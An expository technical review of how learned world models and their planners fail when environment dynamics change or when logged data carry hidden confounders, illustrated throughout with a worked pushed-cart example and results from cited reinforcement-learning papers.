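# Learned world models in changing environments: hidden confounders, structural breaks and adaptation

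## World models, causal graphs and the ways a world can change

A world model is a learned model that predicts an environment's next state or observation from the current one and an action. An agent can use it to predict where an action would lead before taking it, which matters for robots, vehicles and other machines whose real-world mistakes waste time or money. The model has to learn the environment's dynamics, the rule by which states follow from earlier states and actions. This rule is usually probabilistic, since the same push on the same object does not move it equally far every time.

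The idea of a world model is older than present-day machine learning. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, trace it to a control system that Jürgen Schmidhuber described, in which a separate module predicted future inputs from past inputs and actions. Ha and Schmidhuber later showed that an agent can train entirely inside simulations that its own model generates. According to *Changepoint-Aware World Models* (2026), researchers typically study these models under stationary dynamics, meaning dynamics that do not change over time. But real machines pick up loads, wear out and lose sensors, and a model trained before such a change then makes wrong predictions.

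### Learning a model and planning with it

Consider a cart that an agent pushes across a floor. At each step the agent chooses a push a, and the cart moves by

d = b·a − 2u + noise.

The gain b, the distance that one unit of push produces, is 1. The variable u is 1 on a hill and 0 on flat ground, and half of all steps fall on a hill. The noise has mean zero and standard deviation 0.5. A push of 2 therefore moves the cart about 2 units on flat ground and about 0 on a hill.

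A world model learns this rule from transitions, each of which records what the agent had observed, what it did and what it observed next. The replay buffer stores the past transitions on which the model trains. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) gives the standard method, which adjusts the model's parameters to make the recorded outcomes as probable as possible under the model. A model that outputs a single best guess is instead trained to minimise the error of that guess. Suppose the buffer records a and d but not u, and the pushes were chosen independently of the hills. The best straight-line fit is then d ≈ a − 1, because hills take off 2 units half the time, or 1 unit on average. Its errors have a standard deviation of about 1.12 (the square root of 1.25, the sum of a variance of 0.25 from the noise and 1 from the hills), compared with 0.5 for a model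 that also receives u.

The agent plans by feeding the model's predictions back into the model, which produces an imagined sequence called a rollout. Suppose the cart should be 6 units ahead in three steps. The planner compares candidate sequences of pushes and chooses three pushes of 3, since the model predicts that each will move the cart 2 units. The agent carries out only the first push, then plans again from the cart's true position. If the cart is on a hill during that step and moves about 1 unit instead of 2, 5 units remain for two steps, so the next push is 3.5. Control engineers call this model predictive control. Replanning after every step corrects ordinary errors, provided the model is right on average. Alternatively, the agent can use rollouts to train a policy (a direct mapping from observations to actions), so that it need not search at every step.

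World models differ mostly in what they predict. Latent models such as PlaNet and Dreamer compress observations into a short vector, learn how actions change that vector, and check it by reconstructing the observation. Joint-embedding predictors skip the reconstruction and predict the vector of the next observation. They need a safeguard against encoders that map everything to the same constant, which, as Zhu points out, makes prediction perfect but useless. MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, learns only the quantities that planning needs. Other models store the dynamics as rules in text or program code, which a language model can read and rewrite. One such rule might be that a push moves the cart by the size of the push, minus two on a hill.

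### Hidden states, causal graphs and interventions

The cart without a hill sensor is a case of partial observability because the agent's observations leave out something that helps determine what happens next. This is a limitation of the agent, and the transitions still depend on the full state, as *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) points out. Partial observability differs from randomness because memory can help the agent infer what it can't observe, whereas no record of the past would tell it the next value of the noise. In an example from *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020), an agent with a forward-facing camera cannot see behind itself but can remember what was there. Similarly, if a push of 2 moves the cart by 0.1, the odds that it is on a hill are about 1,300 to 1, and if hills last several steps, the agent can use that for its next push.

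A formula can predict well without specifying which variables affect which. A causal graph shows this with arrows from each variable to the variables it directly influences. The cart's graph has an arrow from a to d and another from u to d. The rule that produces a variable from its direct causes is called its mechanism. *A Survey on Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Zeng, Cai and colleagues, 2023) defines a structural causal model as a set of equations, one for each variable, each representing an autonomous mechanism. We can describe the motor as weakening while the hills stay the same only if their mechanisms are autonomous, meaning that each can change without the other.

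An intervention, written do(a), sets a variable to a value from outside, so that its usual causes no longer determine it. A planner needs to predict the result of an intervention, such as setting the push to 2. The recorded data show what happened when the push was 2. In *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025) show that these two results differ when an unrecorded variable influences both the action and its outcome. Such a variable is called a hidden confounder. For example, u would be a hidden confounder if the person pushing the cart had pushed harder on hills.

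### What can change

A structural break is a lasting change in one or more mechanisms, and a regime is a stretch of time in which the dynamics stay the same. Transitions from before a break are stale data if they no longer describe the environment. These terms don't identify which mechanism has changed, and neither does the usual statistical definition of "drift", which covers any change in the joint distribution of the data. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) instead sorts changes by their causal origin, into classes that fit the cart well.

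If the gain b falls to 0.5, the graph keeps its arrows, but one mechanism has a new parameter. Barboza and colleagues call a changed mechanism endogenous drift, or target drift if, as here, it belongs to the variable the model is supposed to predict. If b falls to 0, the push no longer influences the displacement, so the arrow from a to d disappears. They call this structural drift, a term that covers only arrows that appear or disappear and is therefore narrower than "structural break". If b becomes −1, as when someone swaps the motor's wires, the arrow remains but the effect reverses, so every plan now drives the cart the wrong way. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) lists this separately as a change in what actions mean.

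Hills may also become more frequent, covering, say, 90% of steps instead of 50%. The law of motion stays the same, so a push of 2 has the same effect on any given hill as before. But a model that leaves out u has learned an average over hilly and flat steps, and the correct average changes from a − 1 to a − 1.8. Barboza and colleagues prove more generally that when only the frequency of a confounder changes, the effect of an action given the confounder's value stays fixed, while the average effect shifts. They call this exogenous drift when the variable does not influence the recorded actions.

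A new variable can enter the causal graph. A headwind that subtracts 1 unit on half of the steps adds an arrow into d. Similarly, when a robot arm grasps an object of unknown weight, that weight becomes a new variable affecting the arm's motion.

Finally, the observations may go wrong while the world stays the same. If the sensor reports every displacement 1 unit too short, the cart still moves as before. If we draw the reading as another variable downstream of d, only the reading's mechanism has changed. The corruption may be accidental or adversarial noise, a disturbance chosen to make the agent fail.

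The average readings after a push of 2 show how little a single number gives away:

| Change to the cart | Average reading | Class in Barboza and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | – |
| Gain halves (b = 0.5) | 0 | Target drift |
| Push stops working (b = 0) | −1 | Structural drift |
| Push works backwards (b = −1) | −3 | Target drift |
| Hills on 90% of steps | 0.2 | Exogenous drift |
| New headwind on half of the steps | 0.5 | Structural drift |
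| Sensor reads 1 too low | 0 | Endogenous drift, in the reading |

If the agent only ever pushes with 2, the halved gain and the faulty sensor produce exactly the same distribution of readings, not just the same average. But the halved gain requires harder pushes, while the faulty sensor needs to be replaced. A push of 4 distinguishes them, because the average reading is then 1 with the halved gain and 2 with the faulty sensor.

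Barboza and colleagues tested whether the causal class of a change matters in practice by training a decision tree online on artificial data streams that changed every 2,000 samples. When the mechanism between variables changed, accuracy tended to drop and then recover. When only the distribution of a root variable changed, accuracy usually held steady in two of the three causal graphs but suffered in the third. So exogenous changes are often milder, but not always. The learner only classified samples, so the experiments do not cover agents that act on their predictions and thereby change the data they collect.

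### How a change unfolds and how far it reaches

An abrupt change happens between one step and the next. For example, a coil in the cart's motor burns out and b drops from 1 to 0.5 at step 1,000. That step is the changepoint, and the time from the changepoint to the alarm that reports it is the detection delay. A gradual change is spread over many steps, so it has no single changepoint. For example, b falls by 0.001 per step for 500 steps as the battery drains. In a recurring change, old dynamics return, as when the floor ices over every winter and b goes back to 0.5 until spring. An agent without a thermometer then faces a hidden context, an unobserved variable that is constant within a regime and determines which dynamics hold.

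Researchers use these terms differently. Barboza and colleagues reserve "gradual" for a transition in which samples come sometimes from the old mechanism and sometimes from the new one, and they call a smooth change "incremental". In reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward, "gradual" commonly covers smooth change too. The patterns can also overlap. In *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026), an unobserved parameter follows a noisy wave, so the dynamics drift slowly but also return to earlier values.

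How an agent should use its past data depends on the pattern of change. Run and Ding recommend explicit forgetting for abrupt change, averages that favour recent data for gradual drift, and a long memory for recurring regimes, so that the agent can retrieve the relevant episode. These recommendations conflict. Clearing the buffer helps an agent when its motor burns out, but an agent that clears it every autumn has to learn about ice again each year.

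Changes also differ in how many mechanisms they affect. A local change affects one or a few, and a global change affects most of them. Every change in the table above is local. Many researchers expect most real changes to be local, an assumption known as the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis. If this holds, an agent can repair part of its model and keep the rest. There is some evidence that agents adapt faster to small changes. In *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026), a scale car needed about 10,000 steps to adapt to an isolated change in its dynamics and about 40,000 to adapt to the move from simulation to the real vehicle. Two such figures are not enough to support the paper's claim that adaptation time is proportional to the size of the change, particularly without an independent measure of size.

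Experiments often cover only part of this grid. *ε-WM* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses six datasets. One disables a random leg joint of a simulated running robot every 100 steps, which is an abrupt, local change. Another rescales gravity, joint damping and body mass together at the same interval, which is abrupt but much wider. Three vary properties such as payload, friction and motor strength, with brief pulses and impacts in between. The last consists of real aircraft flights with engine or control-surface faults. The paper defines a change as a sudden move to a new, persistent value, so success on these datasets is little evidence that a method can handle gradual changes, such as a battery slowly draining.

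### Why "non-stationary" depends on what the model observes

If the original cart, with b = 1 throughout, alternates between 100 steps uphill and 100 on the flat, the laws of its world never change. But for a model that receives only the push, the equation that fits alternates between d ≈ a − 2 and d ≈ a. An engineer who looked at the model's errors would report an abrupt, recurring change of dynamics. If u is added to the inputs, the apparent change disappears, because a single equation covers every step.

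A time lag can have the same effect. *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) treats agents whose actions take effect late. What happens next depends on actions that are still pending, and if the agent's state leaves them out, fixed dynamics appear to vary from step to step. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the general requirement that the state must contain the information needed to predict the future. A model that violates this requirement can still perform well for a long time, as long as the missing variable happens to stay constant.

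One can therefore often redescribe a changing world as a fixed world with a hidden variable. The hidden-mode Markov decision process formalizes this for an environment that switches among a few modes, each with its own dynamics. *Multi-Agent Informational Learning Processes* (2020) notes that every such process has an equivalent partially observable one with fixed rules. Formally, a latent state can select the whole causal graph in the same way. If a hidden parameter separates the old regime from the new, an agent can tell which one holds only from recent transitions. As Zhang and colleagues observe, a model that predicts from the current state alone therefore cannot detect a change.

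The hidden-mode model assumes few modes and rare switches, and an agent can only recognise a mode that its experience or prior assumptions allow for. Ice that returns every winter fits this model more easily than a cart whose wires someone swaps for the first time. We can still write b as a hidden variable that changed from 1 to −1, but a buffer containing only transitions with b = 1 does not show how the cart behaves at −1. Run and Ding also point out that treating the regime as hidden does not determine which old transitions an agent with limited memory should keep.

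## Why a changed world defeats a learned model and its planner

After a structural break, a planner's model is wrong on average, so its errors repeat in the same direction and replanning may not correct them. Suppose the cart stands on flat ground with its target 5 units ahead. The model receives u, so it correctly predicts d = a while the gain b is 1. Then b changes, but the model still uses b = 1.

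### From a wrong prediction to a wrong plan

If b falls to 0.5, the model still predicts that a push of 2 will move the cart 2 units, but the cart moves 1. Apart from noise, the error is (1 − b)·a, so harder pushes produce larger errors, and there is no error when the cart isn't pushed, however wrong the model's gain is.

Errors build up over a rollout because each predicted state becomes the input to the next prediction. After three pushes of 2, the model places the cart at 6 while the real cart is at 3. Here the errors simply add, but they do more damage when the right action depends on the cart's position. If the plan is to push twice and then turn through a doorway 4 units ahead, the real cart turns at 2 and hits a wall, and the rest of the rollout describes a room the cart never entered. In a small gridworld where an agent must fetch a key and open a door, Wang, Fan and Huang (2026,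 *Not All Errors Matter*) found that errors about task-relevant variables, such as the agent's position, did more harm as the planning horizon grew.

A planner only has to pick the best plan, so even large prediction errors are harmless if they leave the ranking of the plans unchanged. With b at 0.5, however, the errors reverse the ranking. The model predicts that a push of 5 reaches the target and a push of 10 overshoots it by 5, but the push of 10 actually reaches it and the push of 5 stops 2.5 units short. *JEPA-TTT* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of similar reversals in simulated control tasks, where the old model gave the higher predicted score to the plan that did worse. The unadapted model also scored low on average, with a mean of 0.267 out of 1 across eight changes in dynamics. Training its dynamics predictor in the changed environments raised the mean to a peak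 of 0.678, with the same planner and reward predictor.

The largest part of a model's error may not be the part that most affects how the planner ranks plans. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (Min, Li and colleagues, 2026) splits a model's squared error into a centre error, the mistake in the average outcome of all candidate plans, and a response error, the mistake in how the plans differ from that average. Suppose someone has swapped the motor's wires, so b = −1, and the planner compares pushes of 1, 2 and 3, preferring higher positions. The model predicts positions of 1, 2 and 3, but the true outcomes are −1, −2 and −3. The mean squared error is about 18.7, with 16 from the centre error and about 2.7 from the response error. Correcting only the centre gives predictions of −3, −2 and −1, so the planner still chooses the push of 3, the worst of the three. Correcting only the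 responses gives 3, 2 and 1, so the planner chooses the push of 1, the best available.

Min and colleagues ran this comparison on four families of learned models and four tasks, with 300 candidate plans from each of 256 starting states per task. The centre error was larger in 14 of the 16 combinations, but in six of those 14, correcting only the response error ranked and selected plans better than correcting the centre error. In a separate study of another model, correcting the centre error worked better on two tasks, so neither part always matters more. The environments did not change in these experiments, and the corrections used true outcomes that no deployed agent would have.

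Searching over many plans makes misranking more likely, because a planner picks the plan with the highest score, even if that score is high only because the model is wrong. In *Modeling What Changes* (2026), a planner had to push one of three objects to a goal. It succeeded in every episode with a perfect model and in none with either of two learned models, while random actions succeeded 15% of the time. The planner had used the learned models to predict outcomes in situations unlike their training data, and one model predicted that objects would move 5 to 10 cm without contact. After a structural break, a model can also be wrong about situations that resemble its training data.

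The agent learns only from records of what happened under the plans it chose. For example, a shortcut may have been blocked during training and since opened. The model predicts that the shortcut is still blocked, so the planner never sends the cart there, and the agent never records a transition that contradicts the prediction. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that an agent's current policy determines which evidence it encounters.

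In *Adapt for Planning, not just Prediction*, Mete, Kalathil and Kumar (2026) studied models that keep training during use. They compared updates that only reduce prediction error with updates that also favour models in which the goal looks reachable. Averaged over eight settings with changed images, objects or physics, the first kind raised success by 6.9 percentage points over an unadapted model and the second by 13.5. Yet the second kind did not consistently give lower prediction errors on the steps the agent had taken. On one of the two tasks they examined closely, its advantage appeared on a route to the goal that the agent had never taken. However, both kinds reduced success on a two-room navigation task with corrupted images.

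### What replanning hides

Suppose the planner pushes by the full remaining distance r at each step. The cart moves b·r, so the distance left is (1 − b)·r. Ignoring noise, this gives:

| True gain | Distance left after 0, 1, 2 and 3 steps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| b = 1 | 5, 0, 0, 0 | Arrives at once |
| b = 0.5 | 5, 2.5, 1.25, 0.63 | Halves the distance each step |
| b = 0 | 5, 5, 5, 5 | Never moves |
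| b = −1 | 5, 10, 20, 40 | Doubles the distance each step |

The distance shrinks whenever b is between 0 and 2, so this planner tolerates a gain that is wrong by almost 100% in either direction. Even with noise, the halved gain is hard to notice from where the cart ends up, because its position then varies around the target with a standard deviation of about 0.58, compared with 0.5 for the healthy cart. Replanning therefore hides a weakened mechanism, but it can't make up for a missing or reversed one. With the wires swapped, the cart would be 5,120 units from its target after ten steps if the motor had no limit.

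Replanning takes time to correct the error. If the cart must arrive in three steps and spreads its pushes evenly over the remaining steps, a halved gain leaves it 1.56 units short, compared with 2.5 units without replanning.

Experiments with learned models fit this pattern, although they differ too much to compare directly. Mete and colleagues changed the mass or damping in maze tasks, which mostly rescales how the agent responds to an action. An unadapted model that could replan up to 30 times still reached the goal in 85.6% of episodes.

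Suliga, Vanjani and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Residual Adaptation of Pretrained Latent World Models*, had a robot arm push a box to a target, replanning after every action. The unchanged model succeeded in 86.7% of runs on the real robot. When the researchers hid a weight on one side of the box, success fell to 0%, and when they put a cloth under half of the track, it fell to 3.3%. The planner used pushes that had previously moved the box straight ahead, but the uneven load or friction now made them turn the box as well, and a run failed if the box turned more than about 25° from its starting orientation. The shifted weight also defeated a policy trained without a world model, whose success rate in simulation fell from 96% to 0%.

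### The pull of stale data

Training on new transitions should correct the gain, but the replay buffer still contains the old ones. Suppose the agent has recorded 150,000 transitions with b = 1 and 10,000 since the gain fell to 0.5. If the old and new pushes are of similar size, a least-squares fit gives

b ≈ (150,000 × 1 + 10,000 × 0.5) / 160,000 ≈ 0.97.

With pushes of about 2 units, the new transitions alone would be enough to estimate the gain with a standard error of only 0.0025. But the old transitions outnumber them 15 to 1, and the fitted gain would reach 0.75 only after 150,000 new steps. In the meantime, planning hardly improves, with each step leaving 48% of the remaining distance instead of 50%.

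If the wires are swapped, a little new data makes the planner perform worse. The fitted gain is 0.875, so the planner pushes by 1.14 times the remaining distance to make up for a motor that seems slightly weak. The distance now grows by a factor of 2.14 per step instead of 2. The fitted gain turns negative only once the new transitions outnumber the old, though larger pushes would make this happen sooner because they count for more in a least-squares fit.

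*Changepoint-Aware World Models* removes this pull by deleting old transitions once a detector reports a break. *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that how useful the old data remain depends on both the size of the change and whether it lasts.

### The Local Change Adaptation tests

Researchers documented this problem before the current generation of world models. Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, asked whether an agent that observes a change in one place can revise its plans everywhere else. They simplified a test called Local Change Adaptation (LoCA), which Van Seijen and colleagues had published in 2020. The environment has two goals, T1 and T2, and around T1 lies a zone that the agent can enter but not leave. Training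 has three phases:

1. T1 pays a reward of 4 and T2 pays 2. The agent starts anywhere, so it can learn to head for T1.
2. T1 now pays only 1. The agent starts only inside the zone around T1, so it can observe the change but can't revisit the rest of the environment.
3. The rewards stay as in phase 2, and the agent again starts anywhere.

Wan and colleagues call an agent adaptive if it comes close to the best possible return in phases 1 and 2. In phase 2 they also evaluate it from starting points outside the zone, where it should now head for T2. Phase 3 shows whether the agent can learn the new task at all. LoCA changes the reward but not the laws of motion, so it tests a model's reward predictions and how planning uses them.

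The researchers first tested agents that stored their models as tables, in a gridworld where a quarter of moves went in a random direction. Three such agents learned phase 1 equally well, but only one adapted in phase 2. That agent had a one-step model and kept recalculating the values of randomly chosen states, including states it no longer visited.

Another agent had the same model but recalculated only the value of its current state, so during phase 2 it updated no values outside the zone. In this first failure mode, planning relies on a value function that the agent updates only for the state it is in. Van Seijen and colleagues had found that MuZero also failed to adapt, and Wan and colleagues attribute this partly to a variant of the same fault. MuZero trains its value function on targets stored in the replay buffer, and the targets from outside the zone still reflect the old reward.

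The remaining tabular agent predicted two steps ahead from only the current state and the first action. Its policy chose the second action, so the model learned where the old policy would lead. In this second failure mode, the model's predictions depend on the policy used during training, so they are outdated for every place the agent hasn't revisited. Both failing agents mostly moved back and forth and received no reward. An agent without any model did better than either because it kept going to T1 and collecting the reward of 1.

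Wan and colleagues then tested PlaNet and DreamerV2, which learn from images, on a simulated two-jointed arm with two targets. DreamerV2 trained for a million steps in phase 1 and another 500,000 in phase 2. Neither agent adapted. When the replay buffer kept all its data, DreamerV2's model continued to overestimate the reward at T1, and both agents performed poorly in phase 3. This interference from old data in a large buffer is the third failure mode.

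The researchers also tried clearing the buffer at the exact moment of the change and refilling it with 50 episodes of random actions. This relied on knowing when the change happened, which the agents normally would not. DreamerV2 then learned the correct reward at T1, but its predictions for the rest of the environment became wrong. This fourth failure mode is catastrophic forgetting, in which training a neural network on recent data damages its predictions for places the agent has not recently visited.

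The last two failure modes make it hard to choose a buffer size. A large buffer keeps stale data, while a small one causes the model to forget conditions it hasn't seen recently. For example, if the cart's motor weakens during a long stretch on flat ground, a small buffer soon contains only flat-ground transitions, and a neural network may lose what it had learned about hills.

Wan and colleagues avoided this dilemma with a simpler model. They modified Dyna, an older method that plans with a learned model, and gave it a linear model in which each update affected only a few similar states. This version adapted on a task where a car must climb a hill, but a neural-network version did not, even with the best buffer size they tried. This suggests that the shared weights of neural networks cause much of the problem. DreamerV2 dates from 2020, so these results are weak evidence of how well today's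 agents would do on the same test.

### Prediction error as a health check

Recent models remain brittle under other kinds of change. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *stable-worldmodel*, tested three joint-embedding predictors: LeWorldModel (LeWM), PLDM and DINO-WM. In their task, Push-T, an agent pushes a T-shaped block into a target position. The percentage of successful plans fell after most changes to the scene:

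| What changed | LeWM | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50.8 | 50.8 | 20 |
| Agent's colour | 12 | 8 | 18 |
| Block's colour | 22 | 18 | 18 |
| Background colour | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| Agent's size | 22 | 18 | 4 |
| Block's size | 20 | 18 | 16 |
| Agent's shape | 26 | 52 | 18 |
| Block's shape | 12 | 14 | 8 |

The same models reached 94%, 78% and 92% in the platform's standard test, so the first row is the right comparison. Colour changes leave the dynamics alone, so the models presumably fail on them because the images are unlike those they trained on. Changes in size or shape can also alter how the block moves on contact.

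Maes and colleagues also tested whether prediction error separates successful plans from failed ones. They ran 256 trajectories in each of four settings, from familiar training data to random behaviour in heavily altered scenes. Prediction error was higher in the less familiar settings, but within each setting, the errors of successful and failed plans largely overlapped for both LeWM and PLDM. Because of this overlap, a single error threshold would not have identified the plans that were about to fail. The researchers conclude that unfamiliar inputs, rather than the size of the error, are the main cause of failure, but the overlap doesn't establish this.

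Wang and colleagues showed one reason for this by controlling which variables had errors. Two models had almost the same total error, 0.151 and 0.152. The first had added errors only in variables that didn't matter for the task, such as the position of a distracting object, and its planner succeeded 97% of the time. The second had most of its added errors in relevant variables, and its planner succeeded 37% of the time. Across 55 models, total error had a rank correlation of only −0.25 with success. The correlation was −0.84 for an error measure that weights each variable by how much it affects the value of the agent's situation.

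A drop in error can be equally misleading about task success. Suliga and colleagues trained one small correction to their model on the box with the hidden weight and another on the ordinary box. On held-out data, the ordinary-box correction reduced the error 95% as much as the other for the side camera and 72% as much for the wrist camera. With the hidden weight in place, 6% of runs succeeded with the ordinary-box correction, compared with 72% with the weighted-box correction.

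The planning horizon also affects whether a more accurate model plans better. Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, compared three trained versions of LeWM whose one-step errors differed by a factor of seven. When the goal was 25 frames ahead, the more accurate versions succeeded more often. At 100 frames, the least accurate version was by far the best planner, and the other two ended farther from the goal than an agent acting at random. These results come from one task and one training seed.

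Prediction error is still useful. In the experiments by Zhang, Ye and colleagues, further training reduced it by 83% on average, and planning improved after all eight changes. A sudden rise in error can therefore be good evidence that something has changed. But the size of the error is a poor guide to whether plans still work, and a low error doesn't show that the model is sound. A cart whose gain has halved produces an error of 2.5 units after a push of 5, and a cart with a dead motor produces the same error after a push of 2.5, yet only the cart with the halved gain reaches its target. Once it arrives, its pushes and prediction errors are close to zero, although the model's gain is still twice the true one.

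A better check for the cart is to divide the actual movement by the predicted movement, averaged over several sizeable pushes. The ratio is 0.5 for the halved gain, 0 for the dead motor and −1 for the swapped wires, so it separates the change that replanning can handle from the two it can't. More complex environments require a way to decide which variables to check. Wang and colleagues knew the relevant variables because they had built the gridworld. When they estimated the weights from a learned model instead, the method did not work.

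## Hidden confounders and what logged data cannot show

The failures described so far begin when the environment changes. A model trained on records of someone else's actions can be wrong from the start about the effects of an agent's own actions, even with unlimited data and an unchanged environment. This happens when the records leave out a variable that influenced both the action and its outcome, called a hidden confounder.

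### The driver who sees the hills

Suppose the cart recorded its training data while a human drove it. The driver could see the hills and used a push of 2 on them and 1 on flat ground. The gain b is 1, half of all steps are on hills, and the log contains only pushes and movements.

In the log, every push of 2 happened on a hill, where the cart moves 2 − 2 = 0 units on average, and every push of 1 happened on flat ground, where the cart moves 1 unit. An agent that can't see the hills and always pushes with 2 would move the cart 2 units on flat ground and 0 on hills, which averages to 1.

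| Push | Mean movement in the log | Mean movement if the agent sets the push |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |

In the log, movements are smaller when pushes are harder, so a model that predicts movement d from push a learns d ≈ 2 − a. The correct average is a − 1, so the model gets the sign of the push's effect wrong.

The two columns correspond to two different probabilities:

P(d | a) = Σ P(d | a, u) · P(u | a)

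P(d | do(a)) = Σ P(d | a, u) · P(u)

Both predictions sum over hills and flat ground, using the same law of motion. The observational prediction, P(d | a), weights hills by how often they occurred when the driver chose that push, which is 100% for a push of 2. The interventional prediction, P(d | do(a)), weights them by how often they occur overall, which is 50%. The two predictions agree when the push is statistically independent of the terrain.

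More data of the same kind makes the estimate more precise but doesn't bring it closer to the true value. With 10,000 logged steps, the model estimates a slope of −1 with a standard error of about 0.01, and with a million steps the estimate is still −1 but the standard error falls to 0.001.

No algorithm could recover the right value from this log, because a cart that responds differently to pushes could produce the same log. A second cart, on a flat floor, could roll forward 2 units per step by itself and have its wires swapped, so that d = 2 − a + noise. If its driver chooses pushes of 1 and 2 at random, its log has the same distribution as the first cart's, but here a harder push causes the cart to move less. *Counterfactual Rollouts for Offline Contrastive Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the general result that environments with different interventional transitions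 can produce identical observational data.

Testing on held-out parts of the log favors the wrong model. Its mean squared error there is 0.25, as low as the noise allows, while the correct formula a − 1 has an error of 1.25. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a learner can't detect this bias before it starts acting, because it has never measured the effect of an intervention.

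Replanning moves the cart further from the target. If the target is 5 units ahead, planning with the model gives a push of −3, and the cart moves back 4 units on average. The distance grows from 5 to 9, 17 and 33 units over three steps, much as it did with the swapped wires.

### False breaks and missed ones

Suppose the agent now takes over from the driver and chooses between pushes of 1 and 2 at random. The model's mean squared error jumps from 0.25 to 2.25, although the motor, the floor and the hills are the same and only the way pushes are chosen has changed. A monitor that tracks squared error would report a break at the handover, but replacing the motor would not fix it. A monitor that tracks the average error would miss the change, because the model overestimates the movement after a push of 1 by as much as it underestimates it after a push of 2. Handing control back to the driver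 for a while would show that the handover caused the jump, because the errors would return to their old level.

If the agent keeps the driver's log in its replay buffer, the log has the same effect as stale data. With 150,000 logged transitions and 10,000 from the agent's own random pushes, the fitted slope is about −0.88, which still has the wrong sign.

*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) gives an example in which standard methods produce different wrong values for the same environment, depending on who demonstrated the task. A simulated robot has to cross a hallway, and when it is unstable, it must match its step size to a hidden variable. One demonstrator sees this variable and always matches it, while another always does the opposite. The true value of the starting position is 5.0 if the robot is unstable and 5.5 if it is stable, so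 being stable is better. Standard methods estimate 10 for both conditions from the competent demonstrator's data. From the incompetent demonstrator's data, they estimate −23 for unstable and −42 for stable, so stability appears harmful.

Confounding can also conceal a real change. Suppose the driver stays the same, but hills rise from 50% to 90% of steps. A push of 2 still happens only on hills and a push of 1 only on flat ground, so the logged means remain 0 for a push of 2 and 1 for a push of 1, and the model's prediction error doesn't rise. Yet the effect of do(2) has fallen from 1 to 0.2, and the effect of do(1) from 0 to −0.8. The only trace in the log is that the driver now pushes with 2 on 90% of steps, so a monitor would have to track the actions as well as the errors.

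### Agents that confound their own data

The same problem can arise when an agent chooses the actions instead of a human driver. *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues, 2020) studies partial models, which save computation by predicting only some of the future observations. MuZero, the game-playing system described earlier, uses one. If the agent's policy chooses actions using information that the model doesn't receive, that information confounds the model's predictions.

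In their example, an agent that visits a forest meets a teddy bear or a grizzly bear with equal probability. Hugging the teddy gives a reward of 1, hugging the grizzly gives −0.5 and running away gives 0. The plan "visit the forest, then hug" therefore has an average reward of 0.25. Suppose the agent has mostly hugged teddies and run from grizzlies, and the model predicts the reward from the two actions alone. Hugs in the training data nearly always gave a reward of 1, so the model learns a value close to 1 for the plan. If the agent can also stay at home for a reward of 0.6, the planner will still send it to the forest, even though the best behaviour there averages only 0.5.

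The two-step agent in the Local Change Adaptation tests had a similar fault, because its predictions depended on what the old policy would do next. Such a model may work well at first, but its predictions can become wrong when the agent learns a better policy.

Rezende and colleagues propose giving the model a variable through which all of the policy's information passes on its way to the action. This variable blocks what causal researchers call the "backdoor" path between action and outcome. Suppose the driver first forms an intention, "hard" on hills and "gentle" on flat ground, but carries out the other push 10% of the time by mistake. Without the intentions, the log gives mean movements of 0.8 after a push of 1 and 0.2 after a push of 2, so the harder push still appears to move the cart less. With the intentions recorded, the log shows that a push of 2 moved the cart 0 units when the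 driver intended "hard" and 2 units when the driver intended "gentle". Each intention occurred half the time, so averaging the two movements gives 1, the correct effect of do(2), without using any data about the hills.

This works only if every push sometimes occurs with every intention. The original driver made no mistakes, so the driver's log contains no push of 2 on flat ground to calculate from. The method is easier to apply to artificial agents than to human drivers, because engineers can record any intermediate quantity in an agent's program.

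Even a correct prediction for a fixed sequence of actions can undervalue a situation. In the forest example, the corrected model gives 0.25 for hugging and 0 for running, but an agent that looks at the bear before deciding earns 0.5. Rezende and colleagues therefore use their models to evaluate changes to the policy rather than fixed lists of actions.

### Sequence models and their own actions

Sequence models, such as the ones behind chatbots, have a related problem when they generate actions themselves. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on the expert's records, without the prize's location, correctly learns that whichever box the expert opens contains the prize. But if the model picks a box by sampling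 from its own predictions, it then predicts a prize with probability 1, when the true probability is 1/2, because it treats its own choice as evidence about where the prize is. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion.

One solution is to treat the model's own past actions as interventions. Let θ stand for the hidden situation, a for the action and o for the observation that follows. Ordinary conditioning multiplies the prior probability of θ by P(a | θ), the chance that the expert would have chosen a in that situation, and by P(o | θ, a), the chance of the observation. When the model generated the action itself, the first factor is dropped because no expert chose the action. The model then uses the observation that followed as evidence about θ, but not its own choice of action.

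In the cart example, keeping that factor can make an error permanent. Suppose a model trained on the driver's log generates a push of 2 while the cart is on flat ground. The driver never pushed 2 on flat ground, so the model assigns flat ground a probability of zero, and no later observation can raise it. If the model instead treats the push as an intervention, it starts with even odds, and once the cart moves 2 units, the odds in favour of flat ground are about 3,000 to 1.

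Agents that specify a desired result and then copy the actions that accompanied it in the logged data make the same mistake. To move the cart 1 unit, such an agent would choose a push of 1 based on the driver's log, but when the agent makes that push, the cart moves 0 units on average.

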